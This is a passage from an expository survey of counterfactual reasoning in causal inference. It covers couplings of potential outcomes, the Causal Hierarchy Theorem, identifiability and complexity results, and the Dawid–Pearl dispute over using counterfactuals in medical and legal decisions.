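1. For each setting of the parents, find the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into the outcome's distribution. The causal graphical model determines this function, so we can estimate it from data.
2. Choose a joint distribution for the standard normal variables across the different settings.
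3. Apply the functions from step 1 to the variables from step 2.

In the hospital example, we can give each patient one normal variable for recovery if treated and another for recovery if untreated. A correlation of 1 between them produces model A, −1 produces model B, and 0 produces model C. Whatever the correlation, 40% of severe patients recover if treated and 20% if untreated. An analyst can therefore estimate the functions once and then try many couplings without fitting a new structural model each time. According to De Lara, the step that uses the data is typically testable, since we can compare it with experiments, while the choice of coupling is arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

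Some couplings are still impossible. Ranks can't be reversed between every pair of three doses, because if the ranks at doses 6 and 8 are both the reverse of those at dose 4, they are the same as each other. Also, no coupling can make the counterfactual outcome certain for every patient in the hospital. Among severe patients, 40% recover if treated and 20% if untreated, so some patients with the same result on the drug must have different results without it. By contrast, the uncertainty about Alice in the Gaussian process model comes from the modeller's choice, since the additive model fits the same data and leaves no uncertainty about her.

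De Lara warns against the claim, common in papers on causality, that we can "without loss of generality" write a variable as an increasing function of its noise. This is harmless when a paper concerns only observations and interventions, but in a paper about counterfactuals it selects a coupling.

### Which quantities depend on the coupling

Some quantities that involve two potential outcomes are the same in every model. The average effect of the drug in the hospital, P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1), is 20 percentage points in models A, B and C. P(Y_1=1) is the share of patients who recover either way plus the share the drug helps, and P(Y_0=1) is the share who recover either way plus the share it harms. The share who recover either way cancels, so the average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed.

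Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, sort causal quantities by what we need to know about the potential outcomes to calculate them:

| What we need to know | Examples |
|---|---|
| Separate distributions of the potential outcomes | Average effect, difference between medians, dose-response curve |
| Their joint distribution | Share helped, share harmed, probability that the treatment caused an observed recovery |
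| Both outcomes for an individual | The effect of the treatment on one particular person |

If we knew every individual's outcomes both with and without treatment, we could work out the joint distribution of the two outcomes, and from that the separate distribution of each. But we can't work out the joint distribution from the separate ones, and randomisation identifies only the separate ones. The distinction is easy to miss because quantities that sound similar can require different information. The difference between the median outcomes with and without treatment requires only the separate distributions, while the median of the individual differences requires the joint distribution.

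The average effect on the treated is a borderline case. In the hospital, it compares the 48% of treated patients who recovered with the share of the same patients who would have recovered untreated. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so this share is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%. By Pearl's convention, the 28% is a counterfactual quantity because it combines the treatment patients actually received with the outcome under a different one. Wu and Wang class it as interventional because it doesn't depend on the coupling, and all three of our models give 28%. The models give different answers only when we also use the patients' observed outcomes, as in the question about treated patients who recovered.

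Two groups of patients can also look identical in a trial but have different couplings. In an example from Wu and Wang, 60% of patients in each of two subgroups survive with a treatment and 40% survive without it. In one subgroup, the treatment saves 20% of patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%.

The effect on an individual can be given as an interval that is valid under any coupling. Wu and Wang describe how to do this with conformal inference, a method for making prediction intervals, by combining an interval for each potential outcome. In the dose trial, 95% of patients would have health between 5.9 and 9.8 at dose 4, and 95% would have health between 7.8 and 11.7 at dose 6. So for at least 90% of patients, moving from dose 4 to dose 6 would change health by between −2.0 and 5.9. Such intervals, like this one, are often too wide to be of much use.

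### Assumptions that select one answer

Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, so Y_1 ≥ Y_0 for every patient. In the hospital example, this means no patient recovers only if untreated, which leaves model A's response types as the only possibility. The data can refute monotonicity, for instance if severe patients recovered less often when everyone got the drug than when nobody did, but can't confirm it, because model B violates monotonicity and still produces the same recovery rates as model A.

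If we assume that Y_0 and Y_1 are independent among patients of the same severity, we get the response types of model C. Independence is hard to believe for most treatments, since patients who are robust in one situation are usually fairly robust in the other. Wu and Wang report a proposal to assume only that the two outcomes are positively correlated. If we assume that the correlation is zero or positive within each level of severity, the woman's chance of recovering untreated is between 20% and 50%, and the drug harms at most 12% of patients. These ranges run from model C to model A and exclude model B.

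For continuous outcomes, monotonicity is usually not enough. Knowing that a higher dose makes nobody worse off doesn't tell us how much better off Alice would be. The usual stronger assumption is rank preservation, under which a patient at the 10th percentile with one treatment would also be at the 10th percentile with any other. Once we know the two distributions, this determines her counterfactual outcome exactly. (Unordered outcomes, such as which of three complications a patient develops, have no ranks to preserve, and modellers often use Gumbel-max noise for them instead.)

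Additive noise implies rank preservation, because a patient with higher noise has a better outcome at every dose. It also limits which distributions the model can fit. De Lara shows that if an outcome is normally distributed at each dose but its spread changes with the dose, no additive model with independent noise fits. A researcher could therefore rule out additive noise, but a good fit wouldn't confirm it, since the sign-flip model fits the dose trial just as well. Research on counterfactual fairness asks whether an algorithm would have treated the same person differently had their sex or race been different. De Lara complains that much of this research assumes additive noise by default without discussing what this implies.

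Two models can fit the same data and let us recover the noise exactly, yet disagree about counterfactuals. In both the additive and the sign-flip models, Alice's dose and health determine her U, but her health at dose 6 is 6.9 in one and 12.6 in the other. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, work out what else we need to determine counterfactuals. For an invertible equation, they define the counterfactual transport between two settings of the parents as the function that maps a patient's outcome under one setting to her outcome under the other. From dose 4 to dose 6, the additive model's transport adds 1.9 to the patient's health, while the sign-flip model's subtracts her health from 17.6. Both functions turn the distribution of health at dose 4 into the distribution at dose 6, so the data are compatible with either.

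Chen and Du prove that for invertible models, a causal order, the observational distribution and the transports together determine the answer to every counterfactual question. They don't determine the noise itself. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if we can relabel the values of each noise variable, one to one, so that the noise distribution and all the equations of one model become those of the other. Such models give the same answers to every counterfactual question. For example, Alice's predicted health at dose 6 is the same whether we measure her noise in points of health or as a percentile.

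We rarely know the transports, but one condition on the equations is enough to determine them. Suppose each variable is a single continuous quantity and its equation is strictly increasing in the noise for every setting of its parents, or strictly decreasing for every setting. Every transport is then an increasing function, because mapping an outcome back to the noise and then to the outcome under another setting preserves the order of patients. Only one increasing function turns one given continuous distribution into another. So if the noise variables are independent and every combination of values is possible, the causal order and the observational distribution identify every counterfactual quantity. The sign-flip model fails the condition on the equations because its equation is increasing in U at doses below 5 and decreasing at doses above 5. Chen and Du extend the result to variables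 with several components by ordering the components.

The result covers several kinds of neural network that researchers have used to learn structural models. If two such networks fit the observational data perfectly and have the same causal order and independent noise, they will produce the same counterfactuals. The design of the networks already rules out equations like the sign flip, so this match is not evidence that the counterfactuals are correct.

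All these results take the causal graph, or at least the causal order, as given. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, consider the case where it is unknown. They assume additive, independent noise and no unobserved variables apart from the noise. Under these assumptions, the observational distribution and any one compatible graph determine a single counterfactual outcome for each individual, but different compatible graphs can give different outcomes. For example, changing X would have changed Y if X influences Y, but not if Y influences X. They therefore trained a neural network on artificial data from many randomly generated additive models to average over the plausible graphs and return a probability distribution for the individual's outcome.

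The network had the lowest average error of eight methods on six of seven simulated datasets with additive noise, where the true counterfactuals are known. Han and colleagues also report good results in manufacturing and viticulture settings that depart from the assumptions behind the training data. But the network's target distribution reflects uncertainty about the graph and about the functions and noise of an additive model, and omits uncertainty about the coupling. Given unlimited data from the dose trial and no doubt that dose influences health, an ideal version of the network would assign probability 1 to Alice's health having been 6.9 at dose 6.

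## Why answers to one kind of question rarely settle the next kind

Models A, B and C of the hospital predict the same result for every experiment but differ on what would have happened to individual patients. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are typical. By their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, for almost every structural causal model, the answers on one rung leave some questions on the next rung open.

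### When one rung settles the next

Suppose we know everything a model implies on one rung, such as the result of every possible experiment. The next rung collapses to this one if every structural model that matches it on the lower rung also matches it on the higher one. We could then compute counterfactuals correctly from any model that fits our experiments, even if it was the wrong model.

Experimental results can sometimes settle counterfactual questions. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, X is a coin flip and Y := X, like a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on. Any model that matches the experiments must have Y_0 = 0 and Y_1 = 1 in every case, so the counterfactuals are the same in all such models.

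A small example shows why this is rare. A yes-or-no treatment is followed by a yes-or-no outcome, and the two may have a hidden common cause. There are eight kinds of patient, because each patient either would or wouldn't ordinarily get the treatment and has one of four patterns of response to it. The eight shares add up to 1, so seven free numbers determine the answers on all three rungs. Hospital records determine three of these. Two experiments, one in which everyone gets the treatment and one in which nobody does, determine two more. Neither the records nor the experiments determine the last two, which are the couplings of Y_0 and Y_1 among patients who would ordinarily get the treatment and among those who wouldn't.

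| | Hidden common cause possible | No hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers fixed by observation | 3 | 3 |
| Numbers fixed by observation and experiment | 5 | 3 |
| Numbers needed for every counterfactual | 7 | 4 |

If treatment and outcome have no hidden common cause, the patients who took the treatment and those who didn't would respond to it alike. An experiment would then add nothing to the records. The only information still missing is how each patient's outcome with treatment relates to the same patient's outcome without it.

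"Almost every" in the theorem refers to volume. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that agree on every counterfactual as one, and represent each such class as a point whose coordinates are probabilities, much like our seven numbers. The points where any rung collapses have zero total volume (Lebesgue measure), like a flat sheet inside a room. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has zero probability of being one with a collapse. In our example, experiments settle every counterfactual only if, within each group of patients, at least one of the two treatment settings gives everybody the same outcome, which requires some of the eight shares to be exactly zero.

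The theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. It allows any dependence among the noise variables.

### How to build a rival model

To prove that a model's answers to one kind of question don't settle the next kind, we need a second model that gives the same answers to every question of the first kind but a different answer to at least one question of the next.

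For any causal model, there is always another that gives the same probabilities for observations but different results for some intervention. If intervening on one variable in the original model affects another, we can construct a second model in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed ones, with the same joint probabilities as in the original. In this second model, intervening on one observed variable has no effect on the others.

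If no intervention in the original model has any effect, the rival model must include an effect that never shows up in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues start from a model in which treatment and recovery are separate coin flips. In their rival model, each patient has two hidden coins and gets the treatment if the coins match. She recovers if her first coin is heads, or if she is treated and her coins are tails and then heads. The second case never occurs in the records, because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment, so the records again look like two independent coin flips. But if everyone got the treatment, 75% would recover instead of 50%.

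The step from interventions to counterfactuals is harder, because the rival must match the original in every experiment. The solution is to find two noise values that give different responses and swap those responses in a small share of cases. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give an example with a treatment that nobody ordinarily receives. Here ε can be any share between 0 and 50%:

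| Response to treatment | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 50% − ε |
| Recovers only if treated | 0% | ε |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | ε |
| Does not recover either way | 50% | 50% − ε |

In both models, half of the patients recover if everyone is treated and half recover if nobody is. But the treatment makes no difference to anyone in the original model, while in the rival it helps some patients and harms equally many. We can swap in a rival like this whenever patients vary enough in how they respond, but we can't do so for the lamp, because it always responds to its switch in the same way.

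### Why data cannot confirm a collapse

Volume is a somewhat abstract reason to dismiss a possibility, and it depends on how we measure volume in a space of models. Ibeling and Icard ask instead whether we could ever learn from data that a collapse has occurred.

They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, whose probability of accepting it approaches 1 when it is true and stays below some fixed limit when it is false. For example, we can verify that treatment and recovery are dependent, because a large enough sample will reveal any dependence. We can't verify that they are independent, because a dependence could always be too weak for our sample to reveal.

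Ibeling and Icard prove that the sets of experimental results that would settle every counterfactual are "meager", meaning small in a topological sense that doesn't involve volume. A researcher therefore can't verify that experimental results settle every counterfactual, even by continuing to sample from every conceivable experiment. This remains true if we know the order of the variables in time. The proof also covers models with infinitely many variables, such as time series, provided that no single infinite history has positive probability.

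Observations and experiments therefore cannot verify any assumption that lets us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from them. We might still have good reasons to accept one, such as knowing how a drug works in the body.

The result is less severe in practice than it sounds. Suppose all treated patients in a huge trial recovered. If the true recovery rate on the drug is exactly 100%, the drug harms nobody and the coupling is determined. No trial can establish that the rate is exactly 100% rather than 99.999%. But at 99.999%, the drug harms at most one patient in 100,000, which also answers the question for most purposes.

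### What the theorem does not rule out

When a rung fails to collapse, at least one question on it is open, but others may have definite answers. Another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples has patients who choose between an AI physician and a human one:

| | Chose the AI (75% of patients) | Chose the human (25%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with the AI | 90% | 85% | 88.75% |
| Survival with the human | 98.3% | 80% | 93.75% |

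From records, we can get the survival rates of patients with the physician they chose, 90% for the AI and 80% for the human. From a randomised trial, we can get the survival rate of all patients with each physician. How the patients who chose the AI would have done with the human is a counterfactual question by Pearl's convention, but we can calculate the answer from these figures. Overall survival with the human is 93.75%, and the patients who chose the human contribute 0.25 × 80% = 20 percentage points of it. The other patients contribute the remaining 73.75 points, so their survival rate with the human would be 73.75/0.75, or about 98.3%. The same method gives 85% for patients who chose the human, had they been treated by the AI. Each group would do better with the physician it didn't choose, and assigning patients accordingly would raise survival to 95%. We still don't know how many of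 the patients who survived with one physician would have died with the other.

The theorem also doesn't rule out learning about causes from observations. It compares each model with every other model on the same variables, including those with different graphs and hidden common causes. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that many of the field's best-known results concern what we can infer once we add assumptions about the graph.

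We can't draw conclusions about models without hidden common causes from the theorem alone. In our small example, these models form a four-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, so they also have volume zero. If we know the graph of such a model and every combination of values has positive probability, the truncated factorisation lets us answer second-rung questions from observations, but not third-rung questions.

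### Measuring the gap in bits

A missing answer could be a single yes or no, or it could be an enormous table. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much is missing by the length of a computer program. The gap between two rungs is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs all the answers on the higher rung when given the answers on the lower one. If N different sets of higher-rung answers fit the same lower-rung answers, at least one of them needs a program of about log₂ N bits. (These counts are accurate up to a constant that depends on the programming language.)

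One of Emadi's families consists of rooted trees, in which one variable, the root, is a fair coin flip and every other variable copies its parent. With three variables, A, B and C, there are nine such trees. In all of them, A, B and C are all 0 half the time and all 1 half the time, so observation can't tell the trees apart. If we set a variable to 0, however, its descendants also become 0, while the other variables are still 0 only half the time:

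| Tree | Setting A also changes | Setting B also changes | Setting C also changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | B and C | C | nothing |
| A→C→B | B and C | nothing | B |
| B→A→C | C | A and C | nothing |
| B→C→A | nothing | A and C | A |
| C→A→B | B | nothing | A and B |
| C→B→A | nothing | A | A and B |
| B←A→C | B and C | nothing | nothing |
| A←B→C | nothing | A and C | nothing |
| A←C→B | nothing | nothing | A and B |

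Every row is different, so the three experiments identify the tree. The gap is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. There are nⁿ⁻¹ rooted trees on n variables, so the gap is (n−1) log₂ n bits, or roughly n log n.

Graphs with two layers can have much larger gaps. Take a root, m variables in an upper layer that copy it, and m variables in a lower layer. Each lower variable is 1 if the root and all of its parents in the upper layer are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each of the m² possible arrows from the upper layer to the lower one can be present or absent, but all the variables are always equal in the records. Setting an upper variable to 0 forces exactly its children to 0, which reveals its arrows.

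The gap for these graphs is about m² bits, so it grows with the square of the number of variables. With ten variables in each layer, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible graphs. If all are equally likely beforehand, even unlimited observational data gives no better chance of identifying the right one than a random guess. Ten experiments, one for each upper variable, are enough to find it. Emadi shows that the gap remains even if we accept approximate answers, with errors of up to almost a quarter in the probabilities.

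These families are extreme because every variable is an exact copy or a logical function of others. The gap between observation and intervention is smaller under more ordinary conditions. If every combination of values has positive probability and the distribution is faithful to the graph, the gap is at most about log₂(n!) bits, which is enough to pick out one causal order of the n variables. The hospital's three variables have six possible orders, including that of the model in which recovery causes treatment, so picking one takes about 2.6 bits.

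Knowing the graph closes the gap completely, but only if all probabilities are positive and the noise terms are independent. If B always copies A, we never see a case with A=1 and B=0. The probability of a third variable C that depends on both could then be any number in that case, and a number with many decimal places takes many bits to describe. For hidden common causes, Emadi constructs a family of pairs in which one bit about the effect of an intervention remains unknown for each pair, even to someone who knows the graph and where the hidden common causes act.

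### An arrow that no experiment can find

For the gap between interventions and counterfactuals, Emadi uses pairs of variables. Let X and U be independent fair coin flips, with U unobserved, and compare two equations for Y:

Y := U

Y := X XOR U

XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. In the equation Y := U, X has no influence on Y. In the other equation, X makes a difference in every single case. The four combinations of U and X are equally likely:

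| U | X | Y if Y := U | Y if Y := X XOR U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both equations, X and Y look like independent fair coins. Setting either variable to 0 or 1 leaves the other a fair coin. The two models therefore predict the same results for every observation and every intervention. But suppose X was 1 and Y was 0. Had X been 0, Y would still have been 0 under the first equation but would have been 1 under the second. Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair, adapted from Pearl's textbook, for a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, she would still have died in one model and would certainly have survived in the other.

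A staircase light with a switch at each end works like the second equation. Suppose a visitor sets the downstairs switch once a day and notes whether the light is on, while someone else leaves the upstairs switch in a random position before each visit. The light will be on half the time whichever way the visitor sets the downstairs switch, so that switch will seem disconnected. Flipping it twice during one visit would show that it works, because the upstairs switch stays where it is. We can't do the equivalent with a patient who has died.

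So the second model has an arrow from X to Y that no experiment on the two variables can detect. If an arrow means that X affects Y for at least one individual, as it does for Hernán and Robins, then the two models have different causal graphs. If the arrow only describes how the distribution of Y responds to interventions, a graph with no arrow is correct for both.

An arrow can go undetected in this way only if its effects cancel exactly. If U were 1 with probability 0.6, Y in the second model would equal 1 in 60% of cases when X is set to 0 and in 40% when X is set to 1. An experiment would easily show this difference, though it still wouldn't determine the coupling.

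With m separate pairs, each pair hides one bit from every experiment, so the gap is about m bits for 2m variables. Emadi gets a larger gap by letting each of m outputs depend on any selection of m inputs. An output is 1 if an odd number of its selected inputs and its own private coin are 1. The private coins make every output look random in every experiment, which hides all m² possible arrows. Here are the gaps for systems of 20 or 21 variables:

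| Family | What we already know | What is missing | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooted trees | Observations | Interventions | 82 bits |
| Two-layer graphs | Observations | Interventions | 100 bits |
| Pairs with a hidden common cause | Observations and the graph | Interventions | 10 bits |
| XOR pairs | Every intervention | Counterfactuals | 10 bits |
| Outputs with private coins | Every intervention | Counterfactuals | 100 bits |

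A count of bits measures how many alternatives remain, not how much they matter. In the hospital example, the number of bits needed to describe the coupling depends on how many decimal places we want. A patient deciding whether to sue the manufacturer might care a great deal about the first decimal place and not at all about the tenth.

### Missing information and hard computation

It is easy to compute anything about an XOR pair, but computation can't determine which of the two equations is correct. Conversely, a fully specified structural model with thousands of variables determines every counterfactual, but computing one could take too long to be practical.

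Computer scientists often study the difficulty of causal reasoning through satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any structural model makes a given list of statements true. For example, suppose that 60% of patients would recover if everyone got a drug, 40% would recover if nobody did, and the drug harms 30%. A model can satisfy all three statements. If we change the 30% to 50%, no model can, because the drug can only harm the 40% who would recover without it.

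Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, work out how hard this problem is on each rung. The difficulty depends on what the statements may contain, such as compact sums, which use a summation sign instead of writing out every term. The summation sign matters because a sum over all values of 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion terms.

| Statements may contain | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
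|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and their sums, written out | NP | NP | NP |
| The same, with compact sums | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Products as well, written out | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Products and compact sums | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

The entries are complexity classes, and satisfiability is among the hardest problems in each. For a problem in NP, we can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one is slow. The class ∃ℝ concerns whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers, and succ-∃ℝ is the version for systems too large to write out in full.

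The problem gets harder on each rung only in the second row, assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that the three complexity classes are different. On the observational rung, a compact sum can count how many settings of the variables make a logical formula true, and NP^PP is NP with access to a routine for that kind of counting. On the interventional rung, we can make some variables take every possible value while the others respond, which is enough to express logical puzzles with alternating "for all" and "there exists". We can check one intervention at a time and then forget it, so the problem needs only a modest amount of memory, which puts it in PSPACE. A counterfactual statement compares several interventions on the same case, and Dörfler and colleagues explain that checking it requires the whole model at once, which can be exponentially large.

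We need products of probabilities to say that two variables are independent, or to write down the adjustment formula. Once we allow them, counterfactual statements are computationally no harder than observational ones in this classification. The information gaps are just as large as before, so they can't result from computational difficulty.

Even the easiest entries in the table are hard in the worst case. In *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) look for conditions that make the problem manageable when sums are written out and there are no products. For observational statements, it helps if the network linking variables that appear in the same probability has low treewidth, meaning that it is close to a tree. For any fixed treewidth, the running time is polynomial in the length of the list. If the number of values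 per variable is also limited, the exponent of that polynomial no longer depends on the treewidth. Under standard assumptions, low treewidth is not enough for interventional statements, and neither result extends to products.

For counterfactual statements, Ganian and colleagues show that the problem is manageable when there are few variables and each takes few values, however long the list of statements. Like Balke and Pearl, they use response functions and linear programming, with a single hidden variable that selects the response functions of all observed variables at once. If we fix the causal order of the hospital's variables, severity has 2 possible response functions, treatment has 4 and recovery has 16, for a total of 128 combinations. A fourth yes-or-no variable at the end of the order would raise this to 32,768, and a fifth to about two billion.

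## Whether a causal model should represent counterfactuals

No trial of the drug can show whether model A, B or C is right about the hospital's patients. Dawid thinks causal models should therefore leave such questions out. As De Lara recounts, Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) and argued for staying on the interventional rung. Pearl and his colleagues reply that law, medicine and ethics depend on counterfactuals, and that we can learn something about them from data.

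### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

Dawid separates questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. A patient who asks whether a drug will help her is asking about the effects of a cause. If she becomes ill after taking it and asks whether the drug caused her illness, she is asking about the cause of an effect.

Decisions concern the effects of possible actions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) recommends treating a patient if the recovery rate of others like her is higher with the drug than without it. No other rule that uses the same information about patients produces more recoveries. If doses are scarce, they should go first to the patients for whom the drug raises this rate most.

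Trying to work out a patient's potential outcomes doesn't give a better estimate of her chance of recovery. Dawid and Senn compare it to guessing a characteristic that nobody has recorded. If we don't know how ill she is, we have to average over the possible severities, which gives recovery rates of 60% with the drug and 40% without it. Averaging over her possible responses to the drug gives the same rates. In model A, 40% of all patients recover either way and the drug helps another 20%. In model B, 20% recover either way and the drug helps another 40%. Both models give a 60% recovery rate with the drug.

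Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist before anyone chooses a treatment. They think the idea makes sense only if the laws of physics and the present state of the universe determine the whole future. Beckers shares this concern and, in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), generalises Pearl's definitions so that they no longer assume universal determinism. Hospital data can't show whether determinism is true, because deterministic and probabilistic models can fit the same recovery rates. But the argument about averaging holds whether or not potential outcomes are real.

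Dawid accepts that we need more than a causal graphical model to reason about the causes of effects. If a patient took the drug and recovered, the probability of causation, which Pearl calls the probability of necessity, is P(Y_0=0|X=1, Y_1=1), the chance that she would not have recovered without the drug. For the severely ill woman, this probability is 50% in model A, 100% in model B and 80% in model C. Dawid thinks the precision of any one of these answers is illusory.

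Pearl accepts these limits too, and helped derive many of the bounds. The dispute is about whether the bounds are worth having, and whether they should affect how we treat anyone.

### Questions about individuals

Suppose two treated patients who didn't recover sue the manufacturer, and the court will find for a patient if she would more probably than not have recovered without the drug. One had a mild case and the other a severe one. Their chances of having recovered untreated are:

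| | Model A | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Severe case | 0% | 20% | 33% |

Models A and B are the extremes, so the severe patient loses her case whatever the coupling is. The bounds are enough to decide her case but useless for the mild patient's, where the court would need other evidence, such as how the drug acts in the body.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, suggest that courts may not need counterfactuals even when they use counterfactual language. On one interpretation of American malpractice law, a doctor is liable only if it was certain that the patient would not have had the bad outcome "but for" the doctor's actions. That is true exactly when the patient's probability of recovery was one without the treatment and zero with it, and both are interventional probabilities. This works only because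 the standard is certainty, and under a standard of "more probable than not" the coupling matters again, as it does for the mild patient.

De Lara lists credit, harm and individual fairness among the other concepts that researchers define with counterfactuals, and notes that French law recognises fairness only at the level of the individual. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, and would still approve half if they were all men or all women. The lender might ignore sex, or it might reverse every decision if the applicant's sex were different. We could change the entry for sex on an application and rerun the lender's software. But sex may also have affected the applicant's education and income, and we can't observe what those would have been if her sex were different.

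Pearl holds that even an everyday thought like "I should have acted differently" requires a model with equations. Heckerman and Shachter consider ordinary influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and values, adequate for making decisions but not for counterfactual reasoning. Dawid could mostly accept this view. Whether these diagrams are adequate for making decisions depends on what the decision-maker values.

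### A useless drug and a dangerous one

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieved pain for a while, Mueller and Pearl expect that everyone would be happy to take the harmless version, but that people who don't urgently need pain relief would avoid the dangerous one.

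A patient who doesn't know how she would respond has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes the drug, and whichever version it is. If she cares only about surviving and being out of pain, she should take either version. To refuse only the dangerous one, she must think it worse to die because of the drug than to die of the disease.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, state the assumption she rejects as an axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It applies to patients with the same known characteristics who all get the same treatment. Under the axiom, two prospects for these patients are equally good if the actual outcomes have the same distribution, regardless of how the patients would have done if treated differently. They prove that if we add this axiom to the standard axioms of expected utility theory,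 we can evaluate decisions without considering counterfactual outcomes. A causal graphical model is then enough for making those decisions. The axiom is about which outcomes matter, so no experiment could show that it is true or false.

### Giving harm extra weight

We can see what happens without the axiom in our three models of the hospital. Count each recovery as 1, and subtract an extra penalty w for each patient who would have recovered untreated but doesn't recover on the drug. If w=1, harming one patient is as bad as failing to help two. This is the value of treating everyone compared with treating nobody:

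| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share helped | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share harmed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Net gain in recoveries | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Value with the penalty | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20w | 0.20 − 0.12w |
| Treating everyone is better if | always | w < 1 | w < 1.67 |

With no penalty, the models give the same results. They still lead to the same decision as long as w is below 1, so a doctor who gives harm a little extra weight doesn't need to know the coupling.

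If w is above 1, the doctor needs a rule for choosing without knowing the coupling. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that there are several such rules and they can conflict. With w=1.5, the value of treating everyone is between −0.1 and 0.2. A doctor who wants the best worst case would treat nobody. One who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would treat everybody, since that could be at most 0.1 worse than the alternative, while treating nobody could be 0.2 worse. Choosing between these rules is a further subjective decision that someone who counts only recoveries never has to make.

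A decision-maker can care about counterfactual outcomes without needing to know the coupling. Koch and colleagues call a utility additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one option. Trial data identify a utility's expected value if and only if the utility is additive. But when there are only two options, an additive utility always leads to the same choices as some utility that ignores counterfactual outcomes. So for a decision to treat or not, caring about counterfactuals either doesn't affect the choice or requires information about the coupling. With three or more options, additive utilities can lead to choices that no utility that ignores counterfactual outcomes would.

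### Adding records to a trial

Jin Tian and Pearl showed in 2000 that we can narrow the bounds on harm by combining trial data with records of patients who chose for themselves. Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with a drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

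We can work out the rest by subtraction, as we did for the patients who chose between an AI and a human physician. For example, men who want the drug and survive on it are 0.7 × 70% = 49% of all men. That is everyone who survives when all men get it, so the men who don't want it would all die on it. The full results are:

| Survival | Wants the drug (70%) | Doesn't want it (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
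| Men, with the drug | 70% | 0% | 49% |
| Men, without it | 0% | 70% | 21% |
| Women, with the drug | 27% | 100% | 49% |
| Women, without it | 0% | 70% | 21% |

The drug would therefore kill 70% of the men who don't want it, or 21% of all men, and save 49% of all men. It would save 28% of women and kill none. The trial alone shows no difference between the sexes.

The numbers in this example are chosen to give exact answers. Usually, combining the data only narrows the range. For a trial of our hospital's drug that doesn't record severity, the limit on harm was 40% of patients. Adding the ordinary hospital records lowers it to 28%:

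| Data | Largest possible share harmed | Treating everyone is better for certain if |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 40% | w < 0.5 |
| Trial and hospital records | 28% | w < 0.71 |
| Trial with severity recorded | 20% | w < 1 |

So for a doctor with w=0.6, the records would settle the decision.

Mueller and Pearl also criticise the usual way of calculating how many patients a doctor needs to treat to prevent one death. The usual formula is 1 divided by the average effect, which gives about 3.6 for the men. But "prevent" is a counterfactual word, because it implies that the patient would have died without the drug. The drug saves 49% of men in this sense, so the right number is about 2. The usual formula is correct only if the drug harms nobody.

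### Objections to using these estimates

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor sets w=2, and so treats a man only if the chance of saving him is more than three times the chance of killing him. Since 49% is less than three times 21%, the doctor would leave men untreated, and 21% of them would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

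The arithmetic is right, but it judges the rule only by the number of survivors, and a doctor who sets w=2 doesn't think that is all that counts. Koch and colleagues think statisticians should find the best decision for a given set of values and leave the values to the people deciding. Sarvet and Stensrud don't endorse either approach, but they warn policy-makers that optimising a counterfactual utility will generally lead to more deaths. Nobody could check afterwards whether the policy had achieved its aim, either, because no patient finds out what would have happened to her otherwise.

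A better policy for the men is to ask whether they want the drug and treat only those who do. Under this policy, 70% survive. We don't need counterfactuals to discover this, since we can record a patient's preference like any other characteristic.

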